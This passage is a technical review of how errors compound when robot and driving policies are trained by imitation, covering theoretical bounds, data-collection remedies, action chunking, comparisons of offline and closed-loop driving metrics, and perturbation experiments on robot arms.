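| System 2 | −0.95x + 0.3y + u | 0.6y + v | 0.95x − 0.3y | 0 |

Each expert sets x to zero in one step and leaves y to shrink by 40% per step. But if the experts swap systems, x grows by a factor of 2.15 per step, because each expert adds to the deviation that the other would have cancelled.

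Now suppose that the recordings all start with x = 0. Both experts then choose u = −0.3y and v = 0, x stays at zero, and y shrinks in the same way, so the two systems produce identical recordings. These show the policy how to respond to y, but not how to respond to x. If the policy is smooth, then for small x and y it will be close to u = a·x − 0.3y for some number a. The growth factor for x is then 1.2 + a in system 1 and −0.95 + a in system 2. Errors fade in both systems only if both factors lie between −1 and 1, which is impossible because the factors are 2.15 apart and that range is only 2 wide. The best compromise, a = −0.125, makes x grow by 7.5% per step in either system, which turns 1 mm into 1.4 m over 100 steps.

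Both systems are stable without control. In system 1, x would grow by a fifth per step on its own, but it also pushes y the opposite way, and y then pulls x back. The copied action −0.3y cancels that pull, so the policy destabilizes the system by correctly imitating the expert in the only states it has seen.

So far, nothing moves x away from zero. In the full construction, half of the rollouts start in a separate region, where the expert's action is an unknown curved function of the state and only that exact action takes the state to zero. A policy that has learned the curve from a limited number of recordings misses slightly and lands at a small nonzero x, where the recordings don't show how to respond.

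### The exponential bound

The first theorem in the work of Simchowitz and colleagues turns this into a statement about every algorithm that learns only from recordings. Let ε be the error that a good algorithm can reach in the expert's states with n recordings. It shrinks as a power of n, so the supervised part of the problem is tractable. But for any algorithm that returns a *simple* policy, the family contains at least one system in which the expected extra cost of a rollout is at least

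C₂ · min{1.05ᴴ·ε, 1/(M·L²)}.

C₂ is a constant independent of H and n. L is the maximum rate at which the policy's action may change with the state, and M limits how quickly that rate may change. The factor 1.05ᴴ is about 11 at H = 50, 131 at H = 100 and 17,000 at H = 200. More data helps slowly, because halving ε makes the bound reach the same value only 14 steps later, and halving ε takes twice as many recordings even when ε is proportional to 1/n.

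The theorem guarantees growth only up to a cap of 1/(M·L²). With L = M = 1, the cap is 1, and an ε of 0.001 reaches it after 142 steps. With L = M = 10, the cap is 0.001, so the theorem does not guarantee any growth from the same ε. The theorem therefore guarantees more growth for smooth policies than for ones that can change their response abruptly.

A policy is simple if it depends only on the current state and its average action varies smoothly with that state. It may add random noise if the noise has the same distribution in every state. An ordinary network that outputs one steering angle per image roughly fits this description. The simplicity requirement applies to the finished policy, so the theorem also covers algorithms that learn from recordings by methods other than cloning, even if they are given the function used to score the policy. An algorithm given a description of how the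 system responds to actions could avoid the problem by considering only policies that stabilise the system.

Simchowitz and colleagues simulated the construction and measured the largest deviation in the direction that the expert keeps at zero. Errors compounded strongly under behaviour cloning with an ordinary network. Sending no control signal, or random signals unrelated to the state, gave larger errors at first, but those errors stopped accumulating, and both approaches eventually did better than any learned policy. As training went on, the cloned policy's error on held-out expert data fell while its deviation in rollouts rose, which shows that better imitation can make control worse. They designed the system to be difficult and to make doing nothing safe, so we can infer little from the ranking about driving a car, where random steering would be dangerous.

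A stronger theorem covers systems that are unstable without control, like the drifting Mercedes, but that the expert still stabilises. The factor is now 2ᴴ, so an error of one millionth can reach order 1 in 20 steps, and the cap no longer depends on the policy's smoothness. The theorem also covers policies of any complexity, including random ones and ones that remember the past. It applies only to systems with many state variables, at least 43 for a horizon of 100. In unstable systems with few variables, some policies can avoid the exponential growth.

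These theorems guarantee that every algorithm fails on at least one problem in a specially built family, which the researchers choose after seeing the algorithm, so they don't predict what a given car will do. The factor of 1.05 comes from that construction. It applies per step, and 100 steps last 3.3 seconds at 30 steps per second but 20 seconds at 5. Unlike the recordings in the example, real ones usually contain some deviations. Foster and colleagues' walker, which had continuous actions and an ordinary network, showed no horizon penalty. Predicting a car's behaviour would require knowing how its own policy responds near the paths it drives.

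### Data that contain corrections

In the two-system example, a single recording that starts at x = 0.01 and y = 0 would distinguish the two systems, because the expert would apply u = −0.012 in system 1 and u = 0.0095 in system 2. DAgger would get the same information by querying the expert once the policy had drifted to such a state, so the exponential bounds do not apply to DAgger.

Ordinary behaviour cloning can also avoid exponential compounding if the recordings contain enough variation from the start. Simchowitz and colleagues prove this for cases where the expert's states are sufficiently spread out at every step, even when the system is unstable without control. The extra cost is then at most the sum of the cloning error and a term for states near the edge of the data, multiplied by a factor proportional to the horizon. That factor also contains (C/(1 − ρ))², where C and ρ come from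 the stability inequality. For C = 1 and ρ = 0.9, this expression equals 100. The theorem requires the expert's own loop to be incrementally stable, both policies to be smooth, the cloning error to be small already, and the data to vary in every direction of the state. Motorway recordings may contain many small sideways deviations but no example of a car pointing 10° away from the direction of the road.

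Developers can create the variation themselves. One simple way, analysed in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, is to add random noise to the expert's actions as the system carries them out. The recording keeps the action the expert intended, so the policy learns the correction and not the disturbance. This takes one round of data collection, while DAgger takes many.

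The noise moves the system furthest in the directions where the expert's loop amplifies disturbances most. Errors in the policy's actions also grow most in those directions, so the noise doesn't have to reach every possible state. For this to work, the expert must stabilise the system, and the system and the policies must be smooth. Some recordings should be free of noise, because noisy runs drift away from the expert's normal path, and a policy trained only on noisy runs can miss that path however many there are. In a simulated running task, adding enough noise worked about as well as more elaborate methods that collect data over several rounds. In a humanoid task, adding noise was more reliable than DAgger, whose early policies sometimes produced poor data.

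Deliberately disturbing a real car in traffic is dangerous. The shifted and rotated images in NVIDIA's training data serve the same purpose without moving the car, although their steering labels are calculated rather than recorded from a driver.

### Action chunks

An *action chunk* is a short sequence of actions that the policy predicts at once and the system executes without taking new observations. Observing less often in this way can make control safer when the *plant*, meaning the car or robot without its policy, damps errors by itself.

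Suppose that a plant multiplies a deviation by 0.9 at each step when nothing acts on it, and that a bad policy pushes outward by 0.2 times the deviation it sees. If it looks at every step, the growth factor is 1.1. Now let it look only at the start of each chunk and plan its pushes from a mistaken model, in which the deviation shrinks to 0.7 of its size per step. Each planned push is then 0.7 times the one before. The real deviation is larger than the policy expects, but the policy doesn't see this and so doesn't respond to it, while the plant damps the effect of the pushes it has already made. A chunk of k actions multiplies the deviation by

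2·0.9ᵏ − 0.7ᵏ,

which is below 1 for chunks of six or more.

If the plant multiplies a deviation by 1.1 instead, looking less often does harm. Take a good policy that subtracts 0.3 times the deviation, so that looking at every step gives a factor of 0.8. If it plans chunks from the same mistaken model, its corrections also shrink to 0.7 per step and end up too small. Meanwhile the plant amplifies whatever they leave over. Each chunk multiplies the deviation by

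0.25·1.1ᵏ + 0.75·0.7ᵏ,

which exceeds 1 for chunks of 15 or more. The table gives what 100 steps make of a deviation of 1 cm. (The numbers are for illustration, and a real system would stop behaving linearly long before 138 m.)

| Actions per chunk | Plant damps errors, policy pushes outward | Plant amplifies errors, policy corrects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 138 m | under 0.001 mm |
| 5 | 1.3 cm | under 0.001 mm |
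| 10 | 0.2 mm | 0.2 mm |
| 20 | 0.01 mm | 13 cm |

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection* proves a general version of the favourable case. It assumes that the plant is incrementally stable on its own and that the policy stabilises the model it plans with, even if that model is wrong. If the action chunks are long enough, the squared deviation in rollouts is at most a constant, independent of the horizon, times the squared action error in the expert's states. The required chunk length grows only logarithmically with the stability constants, and much longer chunks bring little further benefit.

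Chunking works only if the system executes the chunk. If it predicts twenty actions, carries out only the first and then predicts again, it still closes the loop at every step. In a simulated task where a robot arm hangs up a tool, success rates rose sharply when the arm executed slightly longer chunks, even with the same trained model.

Many robot arms come close to the required stability because their policies output target positions, and a separate fast controller, which counts as part of the plant, moves the arm to each target. A car that receives steering commands does not return to the lane centre after a knock if the wheel is held straight, so the guarantee does not cover chunks of steering commands for such a car. A network that outputs a path for a separate tracking controller is closer to the robot arm, but whether a particular task meets the stability condition has to be measured.

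### Diffusion policies

A *diffusion policy* generates each action by starting from random numbers and removing the noise in stages. Developers usually choose it because it can represent several ways of doing a task. It can also vary its randomness with the state, so it isn't simple in the sense of the first theorem.

Simchowitz and colleagues use a one-variable plant to show why this could help. Suppose the plant multiplies a deviation by either 1.2 or −1.2, and the policy has no information about which. Any fixed smooth response fails in one of the two cases, as in the two-system example. But a policy that adds either 1.2 or −1.2 times the deviation at each step, choosing at random with equal probability, cancels the deviation half the time and multiplies it by 2.4 the other half. After ten steps, the chance that any deviation remains is about one in a thousand, but it would then be more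 than 6,000 times its original size. A policy with memory can do better still by inferring the sign from the plant's response to its first action.

When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated their construction, a diffusion policy compounded errors less than ordinary cloning did, and executing actions in chunks of 4 or 8 improved it further. They call this evidence preliminary, and it does not show that the trained network relied on anything like the coin toss. In the unstable systems covered by the stronger theorem, neither randomness nor memory is enough, so the developer has to collect different data or let the policy interact with the system or the expert.

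## Comparisons of prediction error with driving outcome

If recordings don't show how a policy responds to unfamiliar deviations, its error on those recordings should be an unreliable predictor of how well it drives. Researchers have tested this by scoring the same policies both on recorded data and in closed-loop driving. The usual error measures predict driving performance poorly, although some other scores computed from recordings predict it much better. Compounding errors could explain why the usual measures predict poorly, but so could several other causes.

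### Forty-five steering networks

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 neural networks to steer a car through a simulated town. The networks differed in their training data, depth and training method. An automated expert that knew the exact position of every vehicle and pedestrian controlled the throttle and brake. They tested each network at 11 stages of its training. The offline score was the mean squared difference between the network's steering and the expert's on recorded images. The online score was the share of 25 trips the network completed in a town and weather that were not in its training data.

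The correlation between mean squared error and driving success was 0.39 in absolute value, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one. A linear fit on mean squared error therefore accounts for only about 15% of the variation in success. Other measures correlated more strongly with success.

| Offline measure | Images | Correlation with success |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | Front camera | 0.39 |
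| Mean absolute error | Front camera | 0.61 |
| Share of wrong choices between left, straight and right | Front camera | 0.65 |
| Share of errors above a fixed fraction of the expert's steering | Front camera | 0.64 |
| Mean squared error | Front camera, with disturbances added to the driving | 0.54 |
| Mean squared error | Front and two side cameras | 0.77 |

The team expected a steady bias to one side to do more harm than errors that alternate between sides, as in the one-line model with a growth factor of 1. So they also summed the signed errors over successive images, but this did not improve the correlation. One possible reason is that the errors were all measured on images from the expert's path, and a network may make quite different errors on its own path.

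The side cameras point 30° to the left and right, so their images resemble the view from a car that has turned away from the road. Both the error on such images and the growth factor depend on how a network responds to a deviation, so one would expect the higher correlation if compounding mattered. This evidence is indirect, because side views may be harder and so separate good networks from bad ones more clearly. The coefficients also come from partly different sets of networks, because the team dropped the worse half by each offline measure before calculating that measure's correlation.

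Some of the gap between prediction error and driving outcome has nothing to do with feedback. A single large steering error can cause a crash without any compounding, yet it hardly affects the average error. Codevilla and colleagues examined two networks with similar prediction errors, one of which crashed on every trip while the other completed most of them. The network that crashed could drive straight for a while, but then typically turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. On the recordings, it made one large steering error in a bend.

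The online scores are also noisy. With 25 trips, a network that completes half of its trips in the long run typically scores about 10 percentage points too high or too low, so even a perfect offline measure could not reach a correlation of 1. Two of the team's online measures, the distance driven between infractions and the average share of the route completed, correlated at only 0.44 with each other.

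### Violations that recordings missed

Developers often want to know whether a network is safe enough rather than how it ranks among others. *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2019) tested two steering networks offline and online in each of 50 simulated scenarios. A network passed offline if its mean steering error was below 2.5°, and online if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane centre. The offline and online results disagreed in 44% of scenarios for one network and 34% for the other. In every disagreement, the network passed offline and failed online.

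In 2021, Ul Haq and colleagues tested three networks in 90 scenarios each. The offline and online results disagreed in 46%, 63% and 60% of the scenarios for the three networks. In 150 of the 152 disagreements, the network again passed offline and failed online. In the other two, the car stayed within the limit only because the road was short.

The researchers also report that large offline errors always led to safety violations. However, the networks failed online in 83% of all runs, so most runs with large errors would have failed even if offline error were unrelated to failure. Combined, their results for the three networks show that the car failed in 74 of 76 runs with a large offline error and in 150 of 194 runs with a small one. A large error was thus a fairly reliable warning of failure, but most runs with a small error failed too.

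The researchers attribute the missed violations to errors accumulating over time, but the difference between their two scores could also explain them. The offline score is the mean error over the whole run, while the online score is the largest deviation at any moment. Suppose a network steers perfectly for 19 seconds and is 10° off for one. Its mean error is 0.5°, which passes easily. By the researchers' conversion, that one second at 30 km/h moves the car about 1.4 m sideways, which is a failure even though no small errors have accumulated.

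A single simulation could take 20 to 30 minutes, so the team also looked for conditions under which offline testing would be enough. After running more than 700 scenarios, they found that their best rule for predicting when offline tests and simulations would agree was right 71% of the time. Disagreement was easier to predict for one network, where the two tests disagreed in about 95% of scenarios on curved roads. The rules differed between networks, which makes them hard to apply to a new one.

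### Giving more weight to uncertain moments

The 2018 experiments used small towns and scored only the steering. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, repeated the comparison with longer routes, heavier traffic and networks that also control speed. Their main online measure was the *driving score*, which multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction. The share of wrong choices between left, straight and right now had a correlation of only 0.22 with the driving score. The correlation was 0.56 for the share of errors larger than a given fraction of the expert's steering. Final displacement error had a stronger correlation than either, and the best existing measure reached about 0.61.

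They suspected that a plain average of the error hides rare, difficult moments in hours of uneventful driving, so their measure gives more weight to errors on images where the network is uncertain. To estimate this uncertainty, they ran the network several times on each image with random parts of the network switched off, and checked how widely the outputs varied. This weighting raised the correlation to 0.69. Estimating the uncertainty from several networks instead raised it to 0.80.

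Uncertainty estimates from one fixed network worked about as well when applied to all the others, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.73. This suggests that the weights mostly identify difficult images, not the weaknesses of a particular network. If so, rare mistakes in difficult places explain the result at least as well as small errors that grow.

Aich and colleagues compared 82 models, but these were variants of one driving system. Many were the same network at different stages of training, or with 10% to 30% of its units switched off to include models that drove worse. A wide range of quality usually raises correlations, so the older measures' low correlations are more striking. Tests with small robotic vehicles broadly supported the new measure, although on longer outdoor routes the unweighted action error had a higher correlation with the driving score.

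### A score built from collisions and progress

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* compares published results for whole driving systems and, for seven of them, reports a rank correlation of −0.36 between displacement error on recordings and closed-loop driving score. A rank correlation compares only the order of the systems, and a negative value means that systems with smaller errors tended to get higher driving scores. The p-value is 0.43, so a correlation at least this strong would occur 43% of the time if the two measures were unrelated.

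The seven pairs of values printed in the paper actually give a correlation of −0.14. Without the system that has by far the largest error, the correlation is +0.37, which would mean that systems with larger errors drove better. Seven systems are too few to establish whether prediction error is related to driving outcome, since only a correlation stronger than about 0.79 in either direction would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The data are compatible with either no relation or a fairly strong one.

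The paper then examines a safety-aware score from NAVSIM, a benchmark in which a system plans four seconds of driving from a recorded scene. The other vehicles repeat their recorded movements whatever the system plans. The score for a scene is

NC · DAC · (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP)/12.

NC measures whether the planned path avoids at-fault collisions, and DAC whether it stays on the drivable area. TTC measures whether the car keeps enough time to avoid a possible collision, C whether the ride is comfortable, and EP how much progress the car makes. Each value is at most 1. A path that passes every check scores 0.92 if its progress value is 0.8 and 0.83 if it is 0.6. Any path that leaves the drivable area scores 0. The formula does not include distance from the human driver's path.

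For eight systems, the safety-aware score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the driving score on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark of 220 short routes with reacting traffic. With so few systems, the true correlation could lie anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.98, by a standard approximation. Only three systems appear in both comparisons, which also use different rules for the driving score. The safety-aware score ranks those three correctly, while displacement error reverses their order, but a random ranking of three systems would be correct one time in six.

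Despite these weaknesses, the success of the safety-aware score suggests that displacement error fails as a predictor in large part because of what it measures. The safety-aware score is also an open-loop score, so it should fail too if compounding were the main reason.

The agreement also arises partly because both benchmarks multiply a measure of progress by penalties for unsafe driving, which would tend to favour the same systems. On Bench2Drive, each collision with a vehicle multiplies a route's score by 0.6 and each red light the car runs multiplies it by 0.7, so a completed route with one of each scores 42 out of 100. Compounding may still contribute to the agreement, since a system that plans with wider safety margins may also be better at correcting its own errors.

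It is also unclear whether the figure of 0.90 holds beyond these eight systems. Aich and colleagues tested the NAVSIM score on their 82 variants and found that it tracked the driving score less closely than their own measure did.

SafeDrive does worse in closed-loop driving than its offline score suggests. Of the eight systems compared, it has the best values for avoiding collisions, staying on the drivable area and keeping a safe time margin, but it ranks fifth in driving score. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* attributes this to excessive caution, which loses it points for driving too slowly. But the paper also says that this comparison uses rules that exclude slow driving from the driving score. And SafeDrive has the third-highest progress value, above two of the systems that beat it, so its drop remains unexplained.

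### When a robot's own position misleads it

Developers often train robot policies on noisy sensor readings so that the policies don't rely on those readings too much. *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (Malili, 2026) shows that this training can make a policy less sensitive to sensor errors on recorded data, but that most of this protection can disappear in closed-loop control.

In one of Malili's simulated tasks, a robot arm picks up a can. The policy receives a reading of the can's position, with random noise added during training, and the exact position of the robot's own hand. The recordings come from people who steered the hand towards the can, so the position of the hand also indicates where the can is. Malili calls this second source of information a *proprioceptive anchor*, after proprioception, the sense of one's own body position. The policy combines the two and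 gives the reading a weight of

α = V/(V + s²),

where s is the standard deviation of the training noise and V is the variance of the anchor's error. For diffusion policies on this task, the anchor's typical error is about 7 mm. With 12 mm of training noise, α is then 49/(49 + 144), or 0.25. If someone shifts the reading by 10 mm in a recorded scene, the policy shifts its estimate of the can's position by only 2.5 mm.

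In the recordings, a person who could see the can moved the hand, so the hand's position was independent evidence of where the can was. In use, the policy moves the hand itself. Suppose, as an idealised case, that the reading is 10 mm too far to the right at every step and that the hand's position fully reflects the previous estimate. The policy first shifts its estimate by 2.5 mm and moves the hand to match. It then treats the hand's new position as evidence that the can is 2.5 mm to the right, so its next estimate shifts by a quarter of the remaining 7.5 mm. After five rounds the error is 7.6 mm. The error grows because the policy responds to it, but it cannot exceed the error in the reading.

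Malili gives a more general argument that does not depend on these numbers. Until the gripper touches the can, a reading that places the can 10 mm too far to the right gives the policy the same inputs as a can that really is 10 mm further to the right. A policy that can find a can in a new place must therefore also follow a reading that is persistently wrong.

Malili tested this with constant errors of 10 mm and measured where the hand was when the gripper closed. Fifteen policies passed checks fixed in advance, and all of them followed the wrong reading further than their offline sensitivity suggested. Eight followed it fully, defined as at least 80% of the shift. The other seven followed it partly, contrary to the prediction that all of them would follow it fully.

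The diffusion policies that looked most robust offline did worst at the task, even with perfect readings. The table gives their results for picking up the can.

| Training noise | Offline weight on the reading (α) | Success with perfect readings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 100% |
| 6 mm | 0.53 | 88% |
| 9 mm | 0.35 | 76% |
| 12 mm | 0.25 | 65% |
| 18 mm | 0.14 | 38% |
| 24 mm | 0.09 | 22% |

The same calculation may explain this. With α at 0.09, a policy covers less than 4 mm of a 10 mm shift in five rounds, so it is as slow to find a can in an unexpected place as it is to follow a wrong reading. Even with 12 mm of random noise in the readings during use, no group of noise-trained diffusion policies did better on average than the policies trained on clean data.

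Malili found the link between α and success only after the first experiments. It then trained new policies with 9 mm and 18 mm of noise and, before running them, used their α to predict success rates of 76% and 40%. The actual rates were 76% and 38%. However, the amount of training noise predicts success just as well, so the test does not show that a low α causes the failures. In a second task, fitting a nut onto a peg, diffusion policies trained with 12 mm and 24 mm of noise did equally badly, and the link was weak for ordinary networks. These results all come from simulations with artificial noise and two training runs per setting.

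### Other explanations for the gap

A correlation between offline error and driving outcome across policies is a poor test for compounding. If three policies add errors of 1, 2 and 3 cm at every step, all with a growth factor of 1.1, their deviations after 50 steps are about 12, 23 and 35 m. Offline error correlates perfectly with the outcome, even though all three cars have crashed because their errors compounded. If the policy with the 3 cm errors instead had a growth factor of 0.9, it would end up only about 30 cm off course and be the best driver of the three. Compounding weakens the correlation only to the extent that policies differ in how they respond to their own deviations, so a strong correlation does not rule it out.

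A weak correlation can also have other causes. Several paths are often safe, but displacement error counts every departure from the recorded one as a mistake. Aich and colleagues give the example of merging left or right on a motorway. Both manoeuvres can be equally far from the recorded path, even if one is safe and the other hits a car in the next lane. A model can also score well without any information about the road. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* describes earlier work in which a small network reached leading displacement scores from the car's speed and acceleration alone. For such reasons, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* concludes that displacement errors alone are limited evidence of safe driving.

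Other traffic also affects the driving outcome. Cutting in closely may look harmless when the vehicle behind only replays a recording, but in a closed-loop test that vehicle may brake or swerve and create a new hazard. This feedback effect can occur even if the car's own error does not grow.

Scoring rules and chance can also change the ranking of the systems. Hydra-NeXt gets a driving score of 66 under rules that penalise slow driving and 74 under rules that score speed separately and allow more time. Scores for the same system vary by about 5 points between runs, and four of the seven systems in the displacement comparison are within about 5 points of each other.

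Scoring rules also affect the evidence for the snowball effect. The missed green light example in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* ends in penalties for slow driving and running out of time. The paper proposes the effect only as a candidate mechanism and states that its analysis cannot establish causes.

A cleaner comparison would measure the same quantity in the same policy and change only whether the policy's actions affect what it observes next. Malili's experiments come closest, because they measure in both settings how far a policy follows a wrong reading. The difference between the settings probably does come from feedback. However, Malili recorded the robot's aim only once per attempt, when the gripper closed, so the experiments don't show how the error developed before then. Showing this would require tracking the deviation through a rollout, ideally after a single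 disturbance at a known moment.

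## Experiments on when and where a perturbation does most harm

None of the experiments follows a single, precisely timed disturbance through a whole run. Of those that come closest, some disturb a chosen half of a run, some end a fault partway through or start the robot in a displaced position, and one changes a single action but follows the result for only about a second. They show that damage often outlasts its cause, which makes early disturbances harmful. But sensitivity varies so much from moment to moment that a late disturbance can do more harm than an early one of the same size.

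### Attacks on the first or second half of a run

In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) attacked agents that use a *world model*, a learned model of how the environment responds to actions. At each step, such an agent combines the new camera image with a memory of earlier images and actions to choose its next action. The researchers altered the images slightly, either at random or in ways designed to disrupt the agent. On four simulated control tasks, they compared attacks on every image with attacks on only some.

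The table gives the results for two of the four agents. The score is the total reward in a run, averaged over several types and strengths of attack and divided by the maximum of 1,000, so higher is better.

| Images attacked | R2-Dreamer | Dreamer-InfoNCE |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.581 | 0.512 |
| First half of the run | 0.749 | 0.681 |
| Second half of the run | 0.808 | 0.792 |
| Every second image | 0.771 | 0.730 |
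| Every fourth image | 0.937 | 0.909 |
| Every sixth image | 0.955 | 0.932 |

Both agents did worse when attacked in the first half than in the second, under all five types of calculated attack. With random noise in every sixth image they scored about 0.96 and 0.95, so their undisturbed scores were probably close to 0.96. On that assumption, R2-Dreamer lost 0.21 to attacks in the first half and 0.15 to attacks in the second, while Dreamer-InfoNCE lost 0.28 and 0.17.

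The difference between attacking the first and second halves of a run is good evidence that the harm outlasts the attack. An attack that lowered the reward only while it lasted would reduce the total by about the same amount in either half, even though a second-half attack can't take away reward already earned. A lingering effect lowers the score more after a first-half attack because the agent still has half the run left, whereas a second-half attack ends when the run does. This would happen even if the agents were equally sensitive throughout, so the comparison doesn't show that they are more sensitive early in a run.

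The lingering effect also need not grow. If an attack does equal harm in either half while it lasts, the rest of the difference is 59 points for R2-Dreamer and 111 for Dreamer-InfoNCE, out of about 480 that each could earn in the second half. A simulated walker that has fallen over might lose that much just by taking time to get up. A fairer comparison would extend the run after the later attack and score the same number of steps after each attack.

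Zhang and colleagues interpret the low scores under attacks on every image as a sign of compounding, but the losses from attacking each half separately add up to roughly the loss from the full attack. For R2-Dreamer, the sum is 0.36 and the full attack's loss is 0.38. For Dreamer-InfoNCE, both are 0.45. If damage from the first half made the agent much more vulnerable in the second, the full attack should reduce the reward by more than the sum. The reward may have had little further to fall under the strongest attacks, which would hide such an effect, but the effect isn't needed to explain these scores.

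### What carries the damage forward

Zhang and colleagues propose that the damage persists through the agent's memory. An altered image changes the memory, and the agent computes its next memory partly from the changed one. Their equation for the resulting error in the action has the same form as the one-line model, but it replaces the growth factor with matrices that vary with the agent's state. The equation holds only for small changes. This mechanism could plausibly explain how an early error affects a late action, but they did not test it separately.

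The results for widely spaced attacks suggest that isolated errors fade. Attacking every fourth image instead of every second halves the number of altered images, but the loss falls by much more, from about 0.19 to 0.02 for R2-Dreamer and from 0.23 to 0.05 for Dreamer-InfoNCE. If each altered image did independent harm, the loss would only halve. Three clean images in a row seem to undo most of the damage, while one does not. Many altered images in a row may do lasting harm because they push the agent too far for clean images to bring it back. Similarly, the car's policy in the earlier example corrected small deviations but steered outward after large ones.

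The robot's position can also prolong the effect of an attack, because a wrong action moves the robot and it is still out of place when the images become clean again. The attack that targets memory most directly shows differences between the two halves of 0.06 and 0.13 for the two agents, close to those of most other attacks. The largest differences, 0.11 and 0.18, come from an attack that makes the agent less certain which action to take. If memory were the main route, one might expect the memory attack to show the largest differences. This is only weak evidence against the memory explanation, because every attack works through the images and so also affects the memory. A direct test would clear the agent's memory when the attack stops but leave the robot where it is.

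### Starting from a displaced state

Similarly, *RoboRecover* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for robot arms, gave policies control of a simulated robot partway through runs that had already gone wrong. Some runs had gone wrong naturally, and others because the researchers had added random errors to the actions or steered the robot off course by hand. In each run, the researchers chose a point by which the deviation had become lasting. The simulator replayed the recorded actions up to that point, and then a policy took over with an empty memory and a full new allowance of steps. Failures therefore could not come from corrupted memory or from time lost before the handover.

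In one of the two simulators, six policies completed 85% to 99% of the tasks from the normal starting position but only 38% to 64% from the displaced states. UnifoLM, which did best from the normal start, fell from 98.8% to 48.0%. π0.5 recovered most often, falling from 94.2% to 64.4%. Displacing the robot and the objects around it is thus enough to cause many failures, and a policy's success from the normal start poorly predicts how well it recovers.

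These rates don't measure how often an arbitrary disturbance ends in failure. Li and colleagues discarded deviations that the policy later corrected on its own, and kept only states from which four reference policies recovered in 10% to 90% of trials. This selection makes the benchmark useful for comparing policies, but it excludes errors that fade and errors that the reference policies rarely overcome.

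The outcome also depends on which policy takes over. In the second simulator, all the displaced states came from natural failures of four policies. These policies recovered in only 15% to 20% of trials from states in their own failed runs, while the best alternative policy recovered in 58% to 70%. This comparison is biased against the original policy because the states were taken from runs it had failed. Even so, most of the states were recoverable, and failure depended on how a particular policy responded to them.

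Li and colleagues also tested what happens if π0.5 takes over 30 steps earlier. Its success rate rose from 64.4% to 74.0%. This fits the idea that a deviation becomes harder to correct as it develops. But an earlier start also gives the policy a second chance to avoid the mistake altogether, so the result doesn't show how fast the deviation grew in those 30 steps. (A real robot can move its arm back, but it can't undo a spilled drink.)

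The benchmark's results by stage do not show that recovery is hardest near the beginning of a task, as we would expect if early errors were always the worst. The table gives the average success rates of the six policies in the first simulator when the robot was in a poor position relative to the object.

| Stage to resume | Displaced states tested | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching the object | 49 | 52% |
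| Making contact or grasping | 12 | 43% |
| Moving the object | 16 | 62% |
| Placing the object | 31 | 56% |

Recovery was least common at the moment of contact, which would make sense for a task that depends on a precise grasp. However, that result comes from only 12 states, and in the second simulator the average at contact was 47%, close to the 50% for approaching. The filter for difficulty also tends to reduce real differences between stages.

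Individual policies differ much more. In the second simulator, the policy LingBot-VA recovered from 86% of poor positions while approaching an object but only 22% while placing one. Another policy, Fast-WAM, recovered from 50% while approaching and 65% while placing. A stage that is critical for one policy may therefore be fairly safe for another.

### Releasing a fault partway through

*Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults* (Jo, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) studies disturbances in the robot's body instead of its images. In one simulated experiment, the researchers locked a joint of a robot arm for a set number of steps, then released it and let the policy continue the task. The longer the joint had been locked, the less often the policy succeeded, even though the arm was healthy again. Jo and colleagues attribute this to distribution shift,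 in which the fault gradually moves the robot away from the states in the policy's training data.

Besides changing the size of the deviation, a longer fault ends later in the task, when the robot may already have missed the object or knocked it over. It also leaves less time if the run has a fixed step limit. One control would be to make a healthy robot wait for the same number of steps before it starts, which would measure the effect of lost time alone. As with other persistent disturbances, the result also doesn't separate accumulation from amplification.

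Where the fault occurs matters at least as much as how long it lasts. When one joint stayed locked for the whole run, the success rate of π0.5 depended heavily on which of the seven joints was locked.

| Locked joint, numbered from the base | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 96.6% |
| 0 | 57.4% |
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 37.5% |
| 3 | 5.1% |
| 4 | 85.2% |
| 5 | 86.9% |
| 6 | 66.7% |

Some of these failures are unrelated to feedback, because locking joint 1, which mainly moves the arm up and down, makes many tasks impossible. Jo and colleagues therefore also increased the friction in one joint at a time, which leaves every position within reach. At the highest friction they tested, the average success rate was still only 55%.

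They then tried two ways of compensating for a locked joint. The first adjusted each movement separately, using perfect knowledge of which joint was faulty, but average success fell slightly, from 48.6% to 46.8%. The second was a trained module that also used the recent history of the run. Its training examples left the policy's actions unchanged while the robot's hand was within 2 cm of where it would have been without the fault, and steered the hand back once it had drifted further. With this module, average success rose from 48.4% to 55.2%. The comparison suggests that some failures come from drift that builds up over many steps, since removing the drift helped and correcting single movements did not. However, it isn't a clean test, because only the second method learned from examples of successful runs with a locked joint.

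### Growth after one wrong action

Goyal's robot-arm experiments avoid several of these problems because they change a single action and leave the rest of the run alone. For each state, Goyal simulated eight runs with slightly different errors in one action, fitted a growth rate to each run's distance from the original, and averaged the eight rates.

A state counts as unstable if the deviation at least doubles over the measurement period, and as stable if it at least halves. Over 24 steps, these limits are rates of 0.029 and −0.029 per step. All other states, including those where the sign of the rate is unclear, are unresolved, usually because the rate is too small.

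The table gives the shares for states taken from demonstrations, with the range across the four tasks in each benchmark. The columns for 24 and 8 steps come from the same simulated runs.

| Benchmark | Stable over 24 steps | Unstable over 24 steps | Unstable over 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| robomimic | 0–3% | 15–31% | 61–70% |
| MimicGen | 0–6% | 18–30% | 40–75% |
| RoboCasa | 0–3% | 3–7% | 74–85% |

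Hardly any states clearly shrink an error over 24 steps, but most don't clearly amplify it either. The drop from the 8-step to the 24-step column is steepest in RoboCasa, perhaps because the injected errors were larger there and stopped growing sooner.

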